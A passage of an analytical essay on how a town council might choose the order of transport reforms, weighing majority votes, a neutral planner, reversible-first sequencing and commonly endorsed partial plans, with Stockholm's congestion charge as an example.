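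Voters who want the whole plan to fail could also choose the order most likely to end in rejection. If a majority ride the bus, they might choose an order that suits them and is miserable for drivers. Majority preferences can also be circular, so the result may depend on how the council arranges the vote. Von Weizsäcker warns more generally that majority votes favour the status quo, because most people have adapted to it. If the vote included the option of no plan, that option might always win.

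**A separate planner with no stake could choose the order the town follows.** This could be the blind chooser, such as an engineer, whom evaluators use to check for steering. This method makes the best use of expertise, because an engineer would notice that the drains have to go in anyway, whereas a lottery might send the builders back to the square twice.

It is difficult to guarantee that the second planner has no stake in the result. If it earns its reward when councils adopt its orders, it has a reason to please them. It may also have learned the same habits as the first planner. Even a neutral choice can win people over or anger them by accident. When 12 orders are equally cheap and safe, the engineer has no grounds for choosing between them and might as well draw lots.

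The council could start with the reversible steps, running the buses and trying out the charge before it demolishes the ring road, which it can't undo. If residents hate the early changes, the council can reverse them. By the time it has to decide on the demolition, it will know more about how people respond. When a town is unsure what it will come to value, keeping options open is a strong reason to choose this order.

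Undoing a change doesn't undo its effect on people, however. Stockholm switched off its charge at the end of the trial, but many people had changed their minds by then, and the city voted to bring it back. Reversible steps can therefore prepare residents for an irreversible one, and a planner could choose them for that purpose. The rule may also leave the order partly open. Suppose the council can cancel the buses and the charge but can't easily undo rebuilding the square. The square then comes last, but either of the others can come first. Both orders pass with constant pulls, but with fading pulls, starting with the buses gives 0.55 and starting with the charge gives 0.47, so the verdict depends on which comes first.

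**One option is to build only what people endorse after every order.** In the ratings example, residents preferred a smaller plan, with the buses and the car-free square but no charge, to the old town. They did so at the start and after both orders. The council could build this plan without deciding which residents are right, because all of them agree that it is an improvement.

The parts of a plan may not work separately, though. If the charge was going to pay for the buses, the smaller plan needs another source of money. Without the charge, the buses may sit in the same traffic as the cars. Some plans have no part that people endorse after every order. In others, people may endorse only the pleasant parts after every order, which would leave out every difficult change. A smaller plan is also a new endpoint and needs its own audit.

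As a compromise, the council could combine several methods: put the buses and the square first, draw lots to decide which of them comes earlier, and let residents vote on the charge after living with both for a year. But this puts the charge last, and in the constant-pull model, the two orders that do so are the ones that win every vote along the way and still end in rejection. The council should therefore decide before the vote whether residents' judgment when they choose the charge or their judgment a year later will be final.
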